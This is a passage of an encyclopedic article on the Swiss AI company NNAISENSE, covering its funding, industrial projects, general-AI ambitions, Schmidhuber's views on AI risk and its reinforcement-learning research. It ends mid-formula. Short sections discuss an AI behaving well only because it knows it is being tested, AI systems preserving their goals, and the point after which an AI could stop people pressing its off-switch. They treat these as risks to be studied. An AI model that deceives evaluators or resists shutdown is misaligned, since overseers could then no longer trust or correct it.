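# NNAISENSE, Jürgen Schmidhuber's company for general-purpose AI

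## Founding, investors and industrial customers

NNAISENSE (pronounced "nascence") is an artificial-intelligence company in Lugano, Switzerland. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and four colleagues founded it in 2014. Their ultimate aim was general-purpose AI, a single system that can learn to solve almost any kind of problem, and they expected to reach it through paid work for industry. For most of its history the company therefore built custom software for glassmakers, machine builders and other manufacturers. ACATIS (2025), a Frankfurt asset manager that had worked with NNAISENSE for about a decade, announced on 2 October 2025 that it had bought the whole company. The staff in Lugano now develop a model of financial markets for ACATIS alone.

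Schmidhuber and his four co-founders, Faustino Gomez, Jan Koutník, Jonathan Masci and Bas Steunebrink, came from IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a public research institute in Lugano. The institute is named after Angelo Dalle Molle, an Italian drinks merchant who provided its first funding. He set it up in 1988, and Schmidhuber was an early hire, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's 2018 profile *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget*. Gomez became NNAISENSE's chief executive and still held the post when ACATIS bought the company. Schmidhuber was president while remaining scientific director at IDSIA, and has since given up the presidency, according to the European Commission's short biography *Jürgen Schmidhuber*.

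The five brought long experience with neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a procedure measures the error in the program's output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Schmidhuber's best-known contribution is Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), which he and Sepp Hochreiter published in 1997. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and learns which items to hold in an internal memory, so an early event can still influence the output many steps later. This is useful for speech and translation, and also for factory sensor readings, in which a cause and its effect may be hours apart.

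Both examples so far rely on data labelled with the right answers, which reinforcement learning does not need. The system tries actions, receives a reward that measures how well things went, and learns by trial and error to favour the actions that bring more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action. Gomez and the others valued the method because it can work where engineers do not know the best way to run a process.

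By the mid-2010s, large technology firms wanted people with these skills. "The big companies came in and tried to hire my best people away," Schmidhuber told Bloomberg, whose report appears in EghtesadOnline's *AI Pioneer Wants to Build the Renaissance Machine of the Future* (2017). He said that defending against such hiring was one reason he had to become an entrepreneur as well as an academic. A university institute could not match corporate salaries, but a company with paying customers might come closer. A year later he told Bloomberg Businessweek that he paid researchers private-sector rates for ambitious projects to keep them in Lugano and away from employers such as DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory in London co-founded by his former protégé Shane Legg. The plan had worked at least on a small scale by 2018, when many of the 25 people at NNAISENSE were Schmidhuber's former students.

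### The two funding rounds

NNAISENSE raised its first venture capital, a Series A round, in January 2017 from Alma Mundi Ventures, a Madrid fund. Rajeev Singh-Molares, a partner at the fund, said the investment was between $2 million and $5 million but declined to be more exact. NNAISENSE then had 15 employees. It had sold well under €10 million of work in 2016 and expected to at least double that in 2017.

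Singh-Molares justified the investment by pointing to the company's mix of customers. He told Bloomberg that the large technology firms had a great deal of data, but not data from across insurance, banking, cars and industrial processes. His fund, Alma Mundi, could also introduce the company to potential contacts. In its PR Newswire announcement, the fund described a club of senior executives from hundreds of companies, who met its start-ups several times a year. Much of the announcement covered research from the founders' years at IDSIA, including the 2015 Highway network, which it credited as the first kind of network that people could train with more than 100 layers. The investment was for hiring engineers and researchers to serve manufacturers and financial firms.

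Accounts of the Series B round differ over who led it. Startupticker.ch, a Swiss news service for young companies, reported that the lead investor was SCHOTT, a specialty glass maker in Mainz with annual revenue above €2 billion, and that SCHOTT would take a seat on NNAISENSE's board. The company directory startup.ch dates that report to 21 December 2018. When NNAISENSE later announced the close of the round, in a release carried by Capital Riesgo, it named Samsung Ventures, the investment arm of the Korean electronics group, as lead investor. It listed SCHOTT among the other significant investors, along with the venture arm of the Spanish energy company Repsol. Alma Mundi had increased its stake.

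The release is undated. The best available date for the close is 18 December 2019, when the investor database Unicorn Nest lists Repsol's investment. If that date is right, the round stayed open for about a year, and the two accounts are compatible, with SCHOTT leading the first part and Samsung joining later and taking over as lead investor. startups.one.gob.es, a start-up directory on a Spanish government site, also has two separate Series B entries for NNAISENSE. Neither the directory nor the announcements give an amount for either part.

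TRUMPF, a German manufacturer of laser-cutting and other metalworking machines, also invested. The closing release does not name TRUMPF, but the company lists NNAISENSE in its venture portfolio. Dieter Kraft, who ran the venture arm, discussed the decision in a Metrology News interview, *TRUMPF Partners with NNAISENSE Cutting*. He wanted a financial return, but he also regarded a shareholding as a good way to learn about a company from the inside.

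SCHOTT and TRUMPF were therefore both customers and shareholders. This was useful for a small firm, because each supplied capital, data and a factory in which to prove the software. It also means that both had a stake in NNAISENSE's success when they praised it.

NNAISENSE also had a non-industrial shareholder, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who was a founding engineer at Skype and at the file-sharing service Kazaa. He invested through a company called Metaplanet Holdings. The closing release describes Metaplanet as investing "further", so it must have held a stake already. Tallinn is better known for funding work on the dangers of AI. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which, Semafor reported, organised the 2023 open letter asking the AI industry for a six-month pause. He has mixed investment and philanthropy elsewhere too. Fortune (2020) reported that Tallinn, an early investor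 in the London company Faculty AI, had also given it cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 in two instalments, for a programme on present-day problems such as algorithmic bias and data privacy.

The public evidence shows Tallinn only as an investor in NNAISENSE. The release said he wanted AI put to beneficial uses that align with human values, and it mentioned no conditions on his money. Alma Mundi named Hochreiter as the adviser in 2017, and the board seat went to SCHOTT. Neither funding announcement supports descriptions of Tallinn as an adviser to the company.

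### Inspection, modelling and control

In a trade magazine article, *How intelligent is artificial intelligence really?*, Gomez (2020) divided the company's work into inspection, modelling and control. He argued that NNAISENSE had to build each system to order because ready-made machine-learning products need clean data, which real plants do not produce. Specialists have to adapt the algorithm to the plant, and the plant's own engineers have to judge whether the output is good. The argument is plausible, but building to order made it harder for the business to grow, because a system tailored to one customer is hard to sell to another and more sales therefore required more specialists.

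For inspection, a network is trained on examples that people have already labelled, such as photographs of steel from a production line with the flaws marked. It learns to reproduce the labels, then predicts whether the metal in a new photograph is faulty. This makes the customer's quality control more sensitive, and its inspectors spend less time looking at sound material.

Steel was one of the company's first industries. In January 2017 Alma Mundi wrote that a large steel producer was testing NNAISENSE's software for detecting defects and classifying materials. The fund did not name the producer, but Bloomberg listed ArcelorMittal among the customers that same month, and the two are very probably the same. Neither account describes anything beyond a trial or gives a detection rate, a count of false alarms or a comparison with the existing inspection system. Nearly four years later, Gomez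 did not include steel in his three examples of systems in operation, and mentioned it only as a simple illustration of inspection. The trial may still have led to a working system, because some of NNAISENSE's customers preferred secrecy. Schmidhuber described a powerful medical technology to Bloomberg Businessweek but would not identify its buyer, saying, "We may never disclose it."

The wind turbine inspection system has better evidence of actual use. Sulzer & Schmid Laboratories, a Swiss company, photographs rotor blades from drones, and NNAISENSE's network marks places that seem to need repair. Blade experts then concentrate on those places instead of going through every image. In August 2020 the company was still promoting the system partly on its prospects. Controls, Drives & Automation's *NNAISENSE demonstrates power of AI via new website* (2020) described it as "expected to be" the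 most powerful of its kind. By November, Gomez wrote that a Swiss company was already using it and that inspection took significantly less time. He did not give the time in hours or report how much damage the network misses. The missed damage matters at least as much, because experts who study only the marked areas will not find cracks elsewhere.

Modelling uses sensor measurements of a process over time instead of labelled pictures. The network learns to predict what the process will do next from the readings and settings so far. Engineers call this kind of model a digital twin. They can study it to improve the rules they already use to run the plant, or use it as a simulator to try settings that would be dangerous or expensive to test on the real equipment.

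The main example is glass production at SCHOTT, which melts glass in large tanks at more than 1,600°C, with sensors throughout each tank. Molten glass flows in complicated ways, so a simple correlation between two sensors is not very informative. According to Gomez, the network has to learn how large numbers of sensor readings depend on one another over time. The operator who monitors production uses its output as advice on keeping the melt in good condition, but still makes the decisions. Gomez called the system an "assistant" to the operator.

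Gomez counted the glass system among those in operation, so it was further along than the steel trial. NNAISENSE said in an August 2020 announcement that the software had given SCHOTT "completely new insights" into its process, but did not quantify the benefit in energy, output or rejected glass. By then SCHOTT had been a shareholder for more than a year.

Another NNAISENSE modelling project was for the German 3D-printing company EOS, whose machines build metal parts by fusing layers of powder with a laser. The strength and other properties of the finished part depend largely on how heat spreads during melting. NNAISENSE trained a network to predict a map of that heat from the parameters of a print job. If the actual heat differs from the map, something has probably gone wrong. The machine can also vary the laser's intensity to prevent defects. In August 2020 the company credited the project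 with higher throughput, better quality and less waste, again without giving figures. Gomez was more cautious that November. He listed the system among those in operation but described it as a recent development that highlighted the technology's potential.

Adjusting the laser is an example of control, the most ambitious of the three tasks. A control network takes in the current state of a process from sensors or a camera and outputs an action, such as a new temperature setting or a turn of a steering wheel. NNAISENSE preferred to train these networks by reinforcement learning inside a digital twin, where they could make thousands of bad decisions without doing damage. In principle, the customer's process then runs more efficiently than its engineers could have arranged by hand. In its 2017 announcement, Alma Mundi mentioned chemical plants and autonomous robots as examples of what NNAISENSE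 meant to control.

The control projects that became public were mostly demonstrations. One, for Audi, was a model car that learned to park itself. Another involved the BionicSoftHand, the German automation company Festo's robot hand with soft, air-driven fingers. NNAISENSE and Festo worked on getting the hand to learn to manipulate objects, and they presented the project in 2019 at the Hannover Messe, a large industrial fair. Soft fingers are a sensible test for a learning system because the way they bend is hard to describe in equations. The startup.ch listing includes a video from the event, but it has no success rate and no sign that a factory adopted the result.

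TRUMPF's problem had more obvious commercial value, and it was still unsolved when Kraft described it. A TRUMPF machine cuts parts of many shapes from sheet metal, and someone then has to put each part in the right storage box. Kraft called this step the "missing link" in a fully automatic machine. He said it is harder than it sounds, because the people who do it rely on a great deal of experience with parts of different shapes and thicknesses. An automatic sorter would be worth having only if it kept pace with the machine and made very few mistakes.

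Kraft's team had looked for companies that might manage this and found two, of which only NNAISENSE had the industrial experience to work out a solution. His praise was for the company's promise, since he called the sorter a "potential next step". His other ideas were also plans. He wanted software that would read technicians' service reports, order the spare parts and plan the next visits. In the longer term, he imagined machines at different customers learning from one another without sharing private data. The introduction to the interview describes the two companies as joining forces to "build and implement" a system, which makes the project sound more advanced than it does in Kraft's answers, where he presented no prototype or test results.

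The published figures suggest that this work supported only a small company. startups.one.gob.es estimates annual revenue at $3.8 million for each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and at $3.0 million for 2022. These figures are not from filed accounts, and the three identical years suggest that somebody carried one guess forward. Still, they fit what little else is public. FounderNest's *NNAISENSE*, a database profile from after the sale to ACATIS, puts the company at between 11 and 50 employees, a range that also covers the 15 people it had in 2017 and the 25 in 2018.

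## The plan for general-purpose AI and Schmidhuber's view of its risks

NNAISENSE's founders wanted more than income from their industrial contracts. They expected each job to teach their AI something that would help it with the next, until it could learn almost anything. Schmidhuber, Gomez and their first outside investor, Singh-Molares, explained parts of this plan to Bloomberg in 2017 and 2018. Put together, their argument has four premises:

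1. A learner that keeps its old skills learns new ones faster.
2. Contracts in many industries supply varied tasks, and data that the large technology firms lack.
3. The skills from these contracts can accumulate in a single system.
4. The basic components of such a system already exist, so a small team is enough to build it.

### Learning from one contract to the next

The company modeled its plan on the way a child learns more easily the more she can already do. "We always let it learn something new on top of the previous professions," Schmidhuber told Bloomberg, in the article that EghtesadOnline carried. Gomez said the aim was "not to have to learn a solution for every problem from scratch". The company said it chose projects for what they would add to the machine's knowledge rather than for the highest fee.

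Earlier learning can help with later learning, an effect that researchers call transfer. Schmidhuber (2026) points out in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* that even a standard neural network learns to recognise new images faster after training on other image sets. But photographs have edges, textures and shapes in common, and it is much less obvious what the temperatures in a glass tank have in common with share prices. Transfer between image sets is therefore weak evidence that learning from one NNAISENSE customer's data would help with another's.

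The learner also has to keep its old skills. Training a neural network on a new task changes its weights, which can make it worse at old tasks that depended on the previous values. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to save records of the network performing its old tasks and mix them into the training for the new one. Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *One Big Net For Everything* is about a single network that becomes increasingly capable.

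NNAISENSE could have tested the plan fairly simply by training one network on several customers' problems, then measuring how much data it needed for the next problem compared with a fresh network. Gomez told Bloomberg that early signs of transfer had encouraged the founders, but he gave no figures, and the company appears never to have published such a comparison.

Bloomberg's description of the technology was ambiguous. The reporter first wrote that Schmidhuber had taught a computer to park a car and was showing "that same machine" how to trade stocks and find flaws in steel, but later wrote only that NNAISENSE had "applied similar techniques" to the three jobs. Engineers routinely reuse techniques, but a network that became better at inspecting steel because it had parked cars would have been remarkable. The public accounts of NNAISENSE's customer projects fit the second description, with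 a separate system for each customer.

Some AI researchers were sceptical from the start. The reporter mentioned IBM and the German start-up Arago, both of which had spent years applying AI to unrelated projects "without achieving consciousness". A machine might solve any problem without consciousness, but neither company had built a general-purpose system either, despite already having the variety of work on which NNAISENSE was relying.

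The custom work that each contract required is also hard to reconcile with the founding plan. If skills had been accumulating, each new customer should have needed less custom work than the last. Yet five years after the first funding round, Ralf Haller, who ran sales at NNAISENSE, said in Control Design's *NNAISense launches AI Academy* (2022) that industrial AI always needs some customisation.

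Schmidhuber was confident in a small team because he believed the main ideas already existed. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that AGI would "only take a small team like ours", and that they had many of the "basic puzzle pieces". They had lacked computing power. In Deutsche Telekom's 2017 *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he said that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, and so a million times cheaper in thirty. He conceded that AI had not yet reached the level of a crow or a monkey, but he did not expect to wait many decades. But computing became cheaper for everyone, so large companies could still buy far more of it than a small team could.

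The most general systems of 2026 came from large companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which trained very large networks on vast amounts of data. The Tokyo company Sakana AI (2026) reported that its chief executive, David Ha, described this method at an October symposium as scaling through abundance but argued that there are other ways forward. The large companies' success supports the premise that one system can hold many skills. It counts against the plan to build up those skills through a series of contracts, because the variety came from enormous collections of data and the work took far more money and people than NNAISENSE ever had.

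### Steunebrink's experience-based AI

Bas Steunebrink, the co-founder who directed NNAISENSE's work on general-purpose AI, had a different idea of how to build it. His idea began with a weakness in the Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. A Gödel Machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite will help. Nivel, Thórisson, Steunebrink and colleagues (2013) acknowledged in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* that nobody had fully implemented one.

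Schmidhuber then co-wrote *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016), which argued against relying on such proofs because a proof is only as good as its assumptions, and assumptions about the real world are always incomplete. A machine could prove that a change is safe and then meet a situation that its designers had not foreseen. Löb's theorem also limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are sound, so a machine that relies on proof has trouble verifying that a successor with the same reasoning is reliable. And before it can prove anything, the machine has to find a change worth making, and that search may take impossibly long.

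Experience-based AI relies on trial instead of proof. The system starts from a "seed", a small stock of knowledge supplied by its designers in tiny pieces called granules. It can use each granule in two directions. In an invented example, a granule might link opening a valve with a fall in temperature. The system can use it forwards to predict that opening the valve will lower the temperature, or backwards to work out that it should open the valve when its goal is a lower temperature. By chaining granules, it can connect a distant goal to something it can do now.

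When a prediction fails, or the system reaches a goal unexpectedly, it adds granules that might explain the surprise. A new granule starts with very low confidence. It may make predictions but does not influence the system's actions until experience confirms them. The system deletes granules that predict badly and compresses the reliable ones into more general rules. It also looks for gaps in its knowledge and devises experiments to fill them, as long as the experiments do not conflict with the goals people have given it. Most bad ideas should therefore disappear before they can do damage.

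People set the main goals and constraints and can revise both while the system runs. The system works out its own subgoals, but it must simulate the effects of each one and check them against the constraints before committing to it. It cannot modify the routines that produce the subgoals.

The designers test the system as it grows, much as a school tests children. They give it tasks under "pressure", meaning that it can succeed only by coming close to breaking a rule. Some rules belong to the task and others are permanent, such as not harming people. Depending on the result, the designers may deploy the system, teach it more, discard it or correct their own instructions. They test for understanding as well as success. A system with little understanding can say only whether a picture of an upside-down table shows a table. A better one would explain that somebody could turn the table over and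 put things on it, and the best would work out for itself that it could climb on a table to reach something high up.

The Future of Life Institute paid for part of this work. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that the institute had chosen 37 teams to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, listed Steunebrink's recommended grant as $196,650. The grant was for a project at IDSIA, where he was a postdoctoral researcher, rather than at NNAISENSE.

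The 2016 paper contains no experiments. It cites as a proof of concept an earlier system, AERA, which had learned to hold a real-time dialogue with people by observation. AERA does suggest that a seed can grow, but it doesn't show whether the method scales to anything like general intelligence. The argument that it will scale assumes that the world has regularities the system can exploit and is not too deceptive, especially early in the system's development. These assumptions are reasonable for a supervised laboratory but less so for a factory connected to the open internet.

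A sufficiently capable system could behave well in tests because it knows that it is being tested. Steunebrink and his co-authors saw this problem and wanted to build trust through testing before the system became powerful enough to deceive anyone, but they gave no way of telling when that point was near.

### ARC, the industrial controller

NNAISENSE later announced an industrial control system called the Adaptive Rational Core, or ARC, which it described as the world's first solution for AGI. According to a summary of the press release by Greater Zurich Area, an agency that promotes the region to businesses, a factory that changes its product normally has to stop while experts reprogram the machines. ARC would instead learn step by step and reconfigure a whole industrial operation without expensive downtime. Steunebrink called this a move from narrow AI "towards applied AGI".

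The agency traced ARC's technology to LSTM, which is probably a mistake. In the announcement of a talk, NNAISENSE described Steunebrink's industrial AGI as something much closer to his experience-based AI than to LSTM. The system would continually update a model of causes and effects, and use it to predict the plant's behaviour and plan its next actions. A customer would introduce it in phases. At first it would only model the process, then advise the operators, and later take over control and optimise the plant. In the last phase the customer could give it new tasks.

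Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), who by then gave their affiliation as General Systems Theory, explained the same thinking more fully in *The Holon System*. They did not mention ARC, so it is uncertain how much the two systems had in common, but both descriptions rely on the phrase "work on command". In their example, somebody tells a machine in the middle of a job to stop assembling one product and start on another, with mostly the same tools and a new list of defects to avoid. The machine is working on command if it can respond at once, using its existing knowledge. They treated general intelligence as the degree to which a system can do this.

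That definition makes generality a matter of degree, so ARC could count as a step towards AGI. By the more usual definition, a system that can learn to solve almost any kind of problem, ARC does not qualify, because its announced scope was industrial control. Even within that scope, the public descriptions include no customer, no measurement of downtime saved and no demonstration of ARC switching between products. Steunebrink and his co-authors said that they had implemented Holon, but their paper also has no test results.

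ARC does not support the founding plan either. Steunebrink and colleagues rejected the kind of neural network on which NNAISENSE had built its customer projects, arguing that it stops learning when training ends and so cannot cope with a changed task or plant without retraining. The criticism was fair for most industrial systems, but less so for large language models, which can take on a new task from written instructions while their weights stay fixed. If the criticism was right, NNAISENSE had been accumulating skills from earlier contracts in a kind of network unsuited to general-purpose AI.

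Schmidhuber's standard for self-improvement is still higher. In his September 2026 note, he warned against confusing self-improvement with simple transfer, which the founding argument depended on. A truly self-improving system can rewrite its own learning algorithm, and a surrounding procedure keeps only the rewrites that prove useful. Experience-based AI falls short, at least in the 2016 design, because its granules change constantly but the controller and the rules for adding and deleting granules appear to stay the same.

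Schmidhuber wrote that self-improving software had become practical, but that the full version will also need hardware that improves itself in the physical world. An industrial controller could contribute to such hardware, since computers are made in factories. In 2018 he told Bloomberg Businessweek that the real money would come from "machines building machines", and that he wanted an AI that could make an iPhone. ARC, however, was meant to run a customer's production line. NNAISENSE never suggested that it could also design and build a better computer for itself, which would have been a very different task.

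### Schmidhuber's case against worrying

Schmidhuber expects machines of this kind to surpass people, and he welcomes this. Markoff (2016), in *When A.I. Matures, It May Call Jürgen Schmidhuber ‘Dad’*, quoted his ambition to build something smarter than himself, which would build something smarter still and eventually "colonize and transform the universe". In the Deutsche Telekom interview a few months later, he said he was not worried and nobody else had reason to be.

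He begins by claiming that advanced AIs will set their own goals. Since 1990 he has worked on a mechanism that illustrates how this could happen, and he described it again at the October 2026 symposium of Sakana AI, where he is now chief scientific adviser. One network predicts what will happen next, while another chooses actions. The second receives a reward when it finds something the first can still learn to predict. It therefore invents its own experiments, like a baby who moves a hand and watches what changes.

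Such a machine chooses its own experiments, but a person wrote the rule that rewards discovery, so it doesn't follow that the machine would also choose its ultimate goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will normally try to keep its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still has them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds only for systems that foresee the effects of changing themselves and judge those effects by their present goals. Both outcomes are worrying, because a system that adopts new goals may choose bad ones, and a system that keeps its goals will also keep any mistakes its designers made in them.

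Schmidhuber also thinks that advanced AIs will take little interest in controlling people. Even if he is right, an indifferent AI could still harm people by taking electricity, metal or land from them. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) includes a standard example, in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips builds another AI to pull down buildings for their metal. The paper's overall argument is more hopeful: the paperclip AI might decide not to build a powerful helper, because it would then have to control the helper, just as people have to control AI. But that restraint depends on how the AI improves itself, and indifference to people would not be enough to produce it.

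Schmidhuber's answer to the problem of competition is that most resources are in space. He told Deutsche Telekom that AIs will therefore spread beyond the Earth's "thin biosphere" and could in time colonise the whole Milky Way. This may well be right over millions of years, but the danger comes earlier. An AI that wants the asteroid belt's resources first needs rockets, factories and a great deal of energy, and it would have to get them on Earth, where people are already using them. Having more resources elsewhere also gives it no reason to leave the nearby ones alone. In the same interview, Schmidhuber stressed that robots have to secure their battery supply, a need that could bring them into conflict with people.

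Finally, Schmidhuber does not think anyone can stop the development of AGI. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that it was a matter of time, and described himself as the product of an old, competitive process that he could not help continuing. He connected this with his belief that the universe is a computer simulation whose inhabitants are programmed to pursue progress. Few people will find that persuasive, but competition between companies and countries is a serious reason to expect AI development to continue. People may still affect how fast it goes and what sort of systems they get. If powerful AI is inevitable, there is more reason to work on its safety.

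Part of the disagreement is about values rather than predictions. Schmidhuber told Bloomberg Businessweek that people who remain human for "nostalgic reasons" will no longer be major decision-makers. Many people would regard that as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Schmidhuber sees it as the universe's next step towards greater complexity and thinks people should be delighted to take part. Others who build self-improving AI do not share his calm. Jeff Clune, who co-founded a company to build it, wrote in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he has lost sleep over the risks and takes them "extremely seriously".

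These were Schmidhuber's own opinions, and there is no sign that NNAISENSE adopted them. Steunebrink took the danger much more seriously in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2017), slides he presented under the names of both NNAISENSE and IDSIA at an AI safety conference in January 2017. He agreed that people could not directly control an AI far more powerful than themselves. He concluded that it would have to control itself, and that its ethical values would have to become stable before it could prevent anyone from pressing the off-switch. He called this the "deadline of control". The company's description of Steunebrink's industrial AGI differed even more from Schmidhuber's view, listing "obedience" among the things that would make the system safe.

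## Research on learned control

NNAISENSE's other research on control was narrower than ARC and much easier to test. The company's first two public results, a model car that parked itself and a simulated runner, each came from applying reinforcement learning to a single task. It then published a new training method, Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, and in 2022 it released EvoTorch, a software library for evolutionary search.

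### The self-parking model car

In December 2016 Audi took a 1:8 scale model of its Q2 car to Barcelona for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In Audiblog's *Automatic intelligent parking* (2016), Audi describes the car searching a 3-by-3-metre field for a metal frame that represented a parking space, then parking inside it. Staff moved the car and the frame before each round, according to Audi Magazine's *The art of learning* (2017), so a memorised sequence of turns would not have worked.

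The car's policy began with random choices of direction and improved over several million attempts as an algorithm scored its successes and failures. At half a minute each, one million attempts would have taken nearly a year of continuous driving, so the developers trained the network in simulation and then transferred it to the car, according to Alma Mundi's PR Newswire announcement. The network was recurrent, with a memory like an LSTM's, which is useful when the parking space drops out of view mid-manoeuvre.

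A trained network is easy to copy, but a simulator never quite matches the world. Real tyres slip and real camera images contain glare and shadows, so a policy that relies on some quirk of the simulator can fail as soon as it is used outside it. The Barcelona demonstration is evidence that the developers overcame this problem on a small field, but the announcements include no success rate or explanation of how they did it.

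Audi and Alma Mundi also disagreed about the car. Alma Mundi credited NNAISENSE's technology, developed in close collaboration with Audi, and said the system learned from "only raw camera data". Audi credited its subsidiary Audi Electronics Venture and did not mention NNAISENSE. It said the car had two cameras and ten ultrasonic sensors, and that an on-board computer converted their data into steering and motor signals.

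NNAISENSE was almost certainly involved in the parking work. The title of a video listed by startup.ch describes the work as a collaboration between NNAISENSE and Audi Electronics Venture, and Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that three miniature cars in NNAISENSE's office had helped refine Audi's parking software. The role of the ultrasonic sensors is less clear. Audi's wording suggests that they helped to steer, though the network may have steered by camera alone, with the sensors there to prevent collisions. In that case, the network would have had to learn to infer distance from images, whereas an ultrasonic sensor measures it directly.

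Audi said that its developers would next transfer the search for a parking space to a real car, and in March 2017 it still described this as a future step. Its later web page on its driver-assistance technology, *zFAS*, again presented the Q2 only as a scale model. The page included a full-size car, the Q7 deep learning concept, but that was a separate project with the chip maker NVIDIA. The Q7 learned to follow a track from a human driver's example, whereas the Q2 had learned to park by trial and error. No full-size successor to the Q2 appears in these accounts.

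### The Learning to Run contest

A year after the Audi demonstration, NNAISENSE won a NIPS contest for controllers that could make a simulated human body run. The organisers, Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, described the contest in *Learning to Run challenge* (2018). They hoped that realistic simulated movement would eventually help doctors plan surgery and engineers design prosthetic limbs.

The body had 18 muscles, nine in each leg. Every hundredth of a second, the controller received 41 numbers describing the body's position and movement and the next obstacle. It returned 18 numbers between 0 and 1, which set how strongly to excite each muscle. Muscles respond with a delay and pull on the bones through elastic tendons, so the controller could not set the angle of a knee directly. The body moved only in a vertical plane and could not fall sideways, which made the task easier than real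 running in that respect.

A run lasted ten seconds, or until the pelvis dropped below 65 centimetres, which counted as a fall. The score was the distance the pelvis travelled in metres, minus a penalty for straining the ligaments. The organisers set the penalty far too low by mistake, so the score depended almost entirely on distance. To make the course harder, they weakened a hip muscle by varying amounts and fixed soft balls to the ground as obstacles. The final course had ten balls instead of the three in the training environments, and nobody knew in advance where they would be.

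The contest attracted 442 teams. The organisers' sample controller scored about 20, and the best entry scored 45.97. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, NNAISENSE's runner reached 4.6 metres per second, against 4.2 for a team from China. Escalera and Weimer (2018), in *The NIPS ’17 Competition*, put the winning speed at around 4.5 metres per second and compared it to fast human jogging. The prize was a computer worth $70,000. "It was important to show what we could do," Koutník told Bloomberg Businessweek.

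The slow simulator was the main obstacle to training. Sharada Mohanty, one of the organisers, told Computer Vision News (2018) that it was about 1,600 times slower than other simulators commonly used for humanoids. Six of nine leading teams therefore built on an algorithm that reuses old experience and needs fewer simulated runs. The others used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which runs the current policy for a while, then makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, while limiting how far the policy can change at once.

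NNAISENSE was very probably in the second group, because the settings in its published code are typical of PPO. According to the notes to that code, *The Winning Solution for the Learning To Run Challenge 2017*, the team simplified the problem by restricting the network to switching each muscle fully on or fully off. It trained the network in three stages, with each later stage starting from the previous stage's network. In the sample commands, the last stage puts all ten obstacles on the course and makes much smaller adjustments to the weights.

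People also guided the training, mostly in the first stage, when the team started several runs, watched the results and continued the most promising ones. This helped because a learner can get stuck with a poor style of running. Mohanty recalled that some early leaders in the contest ended up hopping. The whole process took at least a couple of weeks on a machine with 128 processors, and NNAISENSE warned that others would struggle to repeat it, partly because the company had lost the original random seeds. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018), in which eight other teams described their methods, also reports many shortcuts and rules of thumb. The win was therefore good evidence of NNAISENSE's engineering skill, but not of a system that could learn a new task with little human help.

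The winning runner was fast but not especially steady. NNAISENSE tested three versions over 4,000 runs each, and they fell in 8 to 10 per cent of runs. One version averaged 46.0 points when it stayed upright and 43.5 overall, so its runs that ended in a fall must have averaged only about 18. The organisers judged the final on ten runs. One fall would have reduced this version's average to about 43, still just ahead of the roughly 42 points that the Chinese team's speed implies, but a second would probably have lost NNAISENSE the contest. At that rate, the chance of no more than one fall in ten runs is almost four in five. NNAISENSE deserved to win, but a factory could not use a controller that failed once in every 11 or 12 attempts.

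The organisers also compared the best entries with people running at 4 metres per second. The simulated legs pushed off the ground similarly, but the hips swung too far and the knees were too bent when the foot landed. Later contests were harder. Song, Kidziński and colleagues (2021) reported in *Deep reinforcement learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation* that by 2019 entrants had to make a three-dimensional body walk, turn and stop on request.

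### Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) suggested that the winning runner could also generate examples for a new kind of agent, which would then improve on them by itself. Many reinforcement-learning systems predict how much reward each action will bring, then choose the one with the highest predicted reward. Schmidhuber's agent instead receives the desired reward as an input, in a command such as "get so much reward within so much time", and outputs an action.

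The aim was to replace reinforcement learning with supervised learning, or training on labelled examples, which is usually more stable. In many reinforcement-learning methods, the network's own predictions help to set its training targets, so the targets move as the network learns. The switch is difficult because a reward indicates how well the agent did, but not what it should have done. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) quotes a 2004 judgement by two leading researchers that there is in general no way to turn a reinforcement-learning problem into a supervised one.

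Their way round this was hindsight. Whatever an agent did, it did the right thing for achieving the result that it actually got. Suppose that an agent goes left and then right twice, earning rewards of 1, 0 and 4. Each stretch of this short episode, which is invented for illustration, becomes a training example:

| Starting state | Steps allowed | Reward requested | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
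| First | 1 | 1 | Left |
| First | 2 | 1 | Left |
| First | 3 | 5 | Left |
| Second | 1 | 0 | Right |
| Second | 2 | 4 | Right |
| Third | 1 | 4 | Right |

Three steps produce six examples, and Schmidhuber calculated that a trial of 1,000 steps would produce about half a million. Srivastava and colleagues used only the stretches that ran to the end of an episode, here the third, fifth and sixth rows. This left some data unused but simplified the task, because the agent had to learn fewer kinds of command.

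The network that learns from these examples is the behaviour function. Its inputs are the current state *s*, the desired return *dʳ* (the total reward requested) and the desired horizon *dʰ* (the number of steps allowed). Its output is a probability for each action *a*. In a very small world, the behaviour function is just a matter of counting:

$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N_a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

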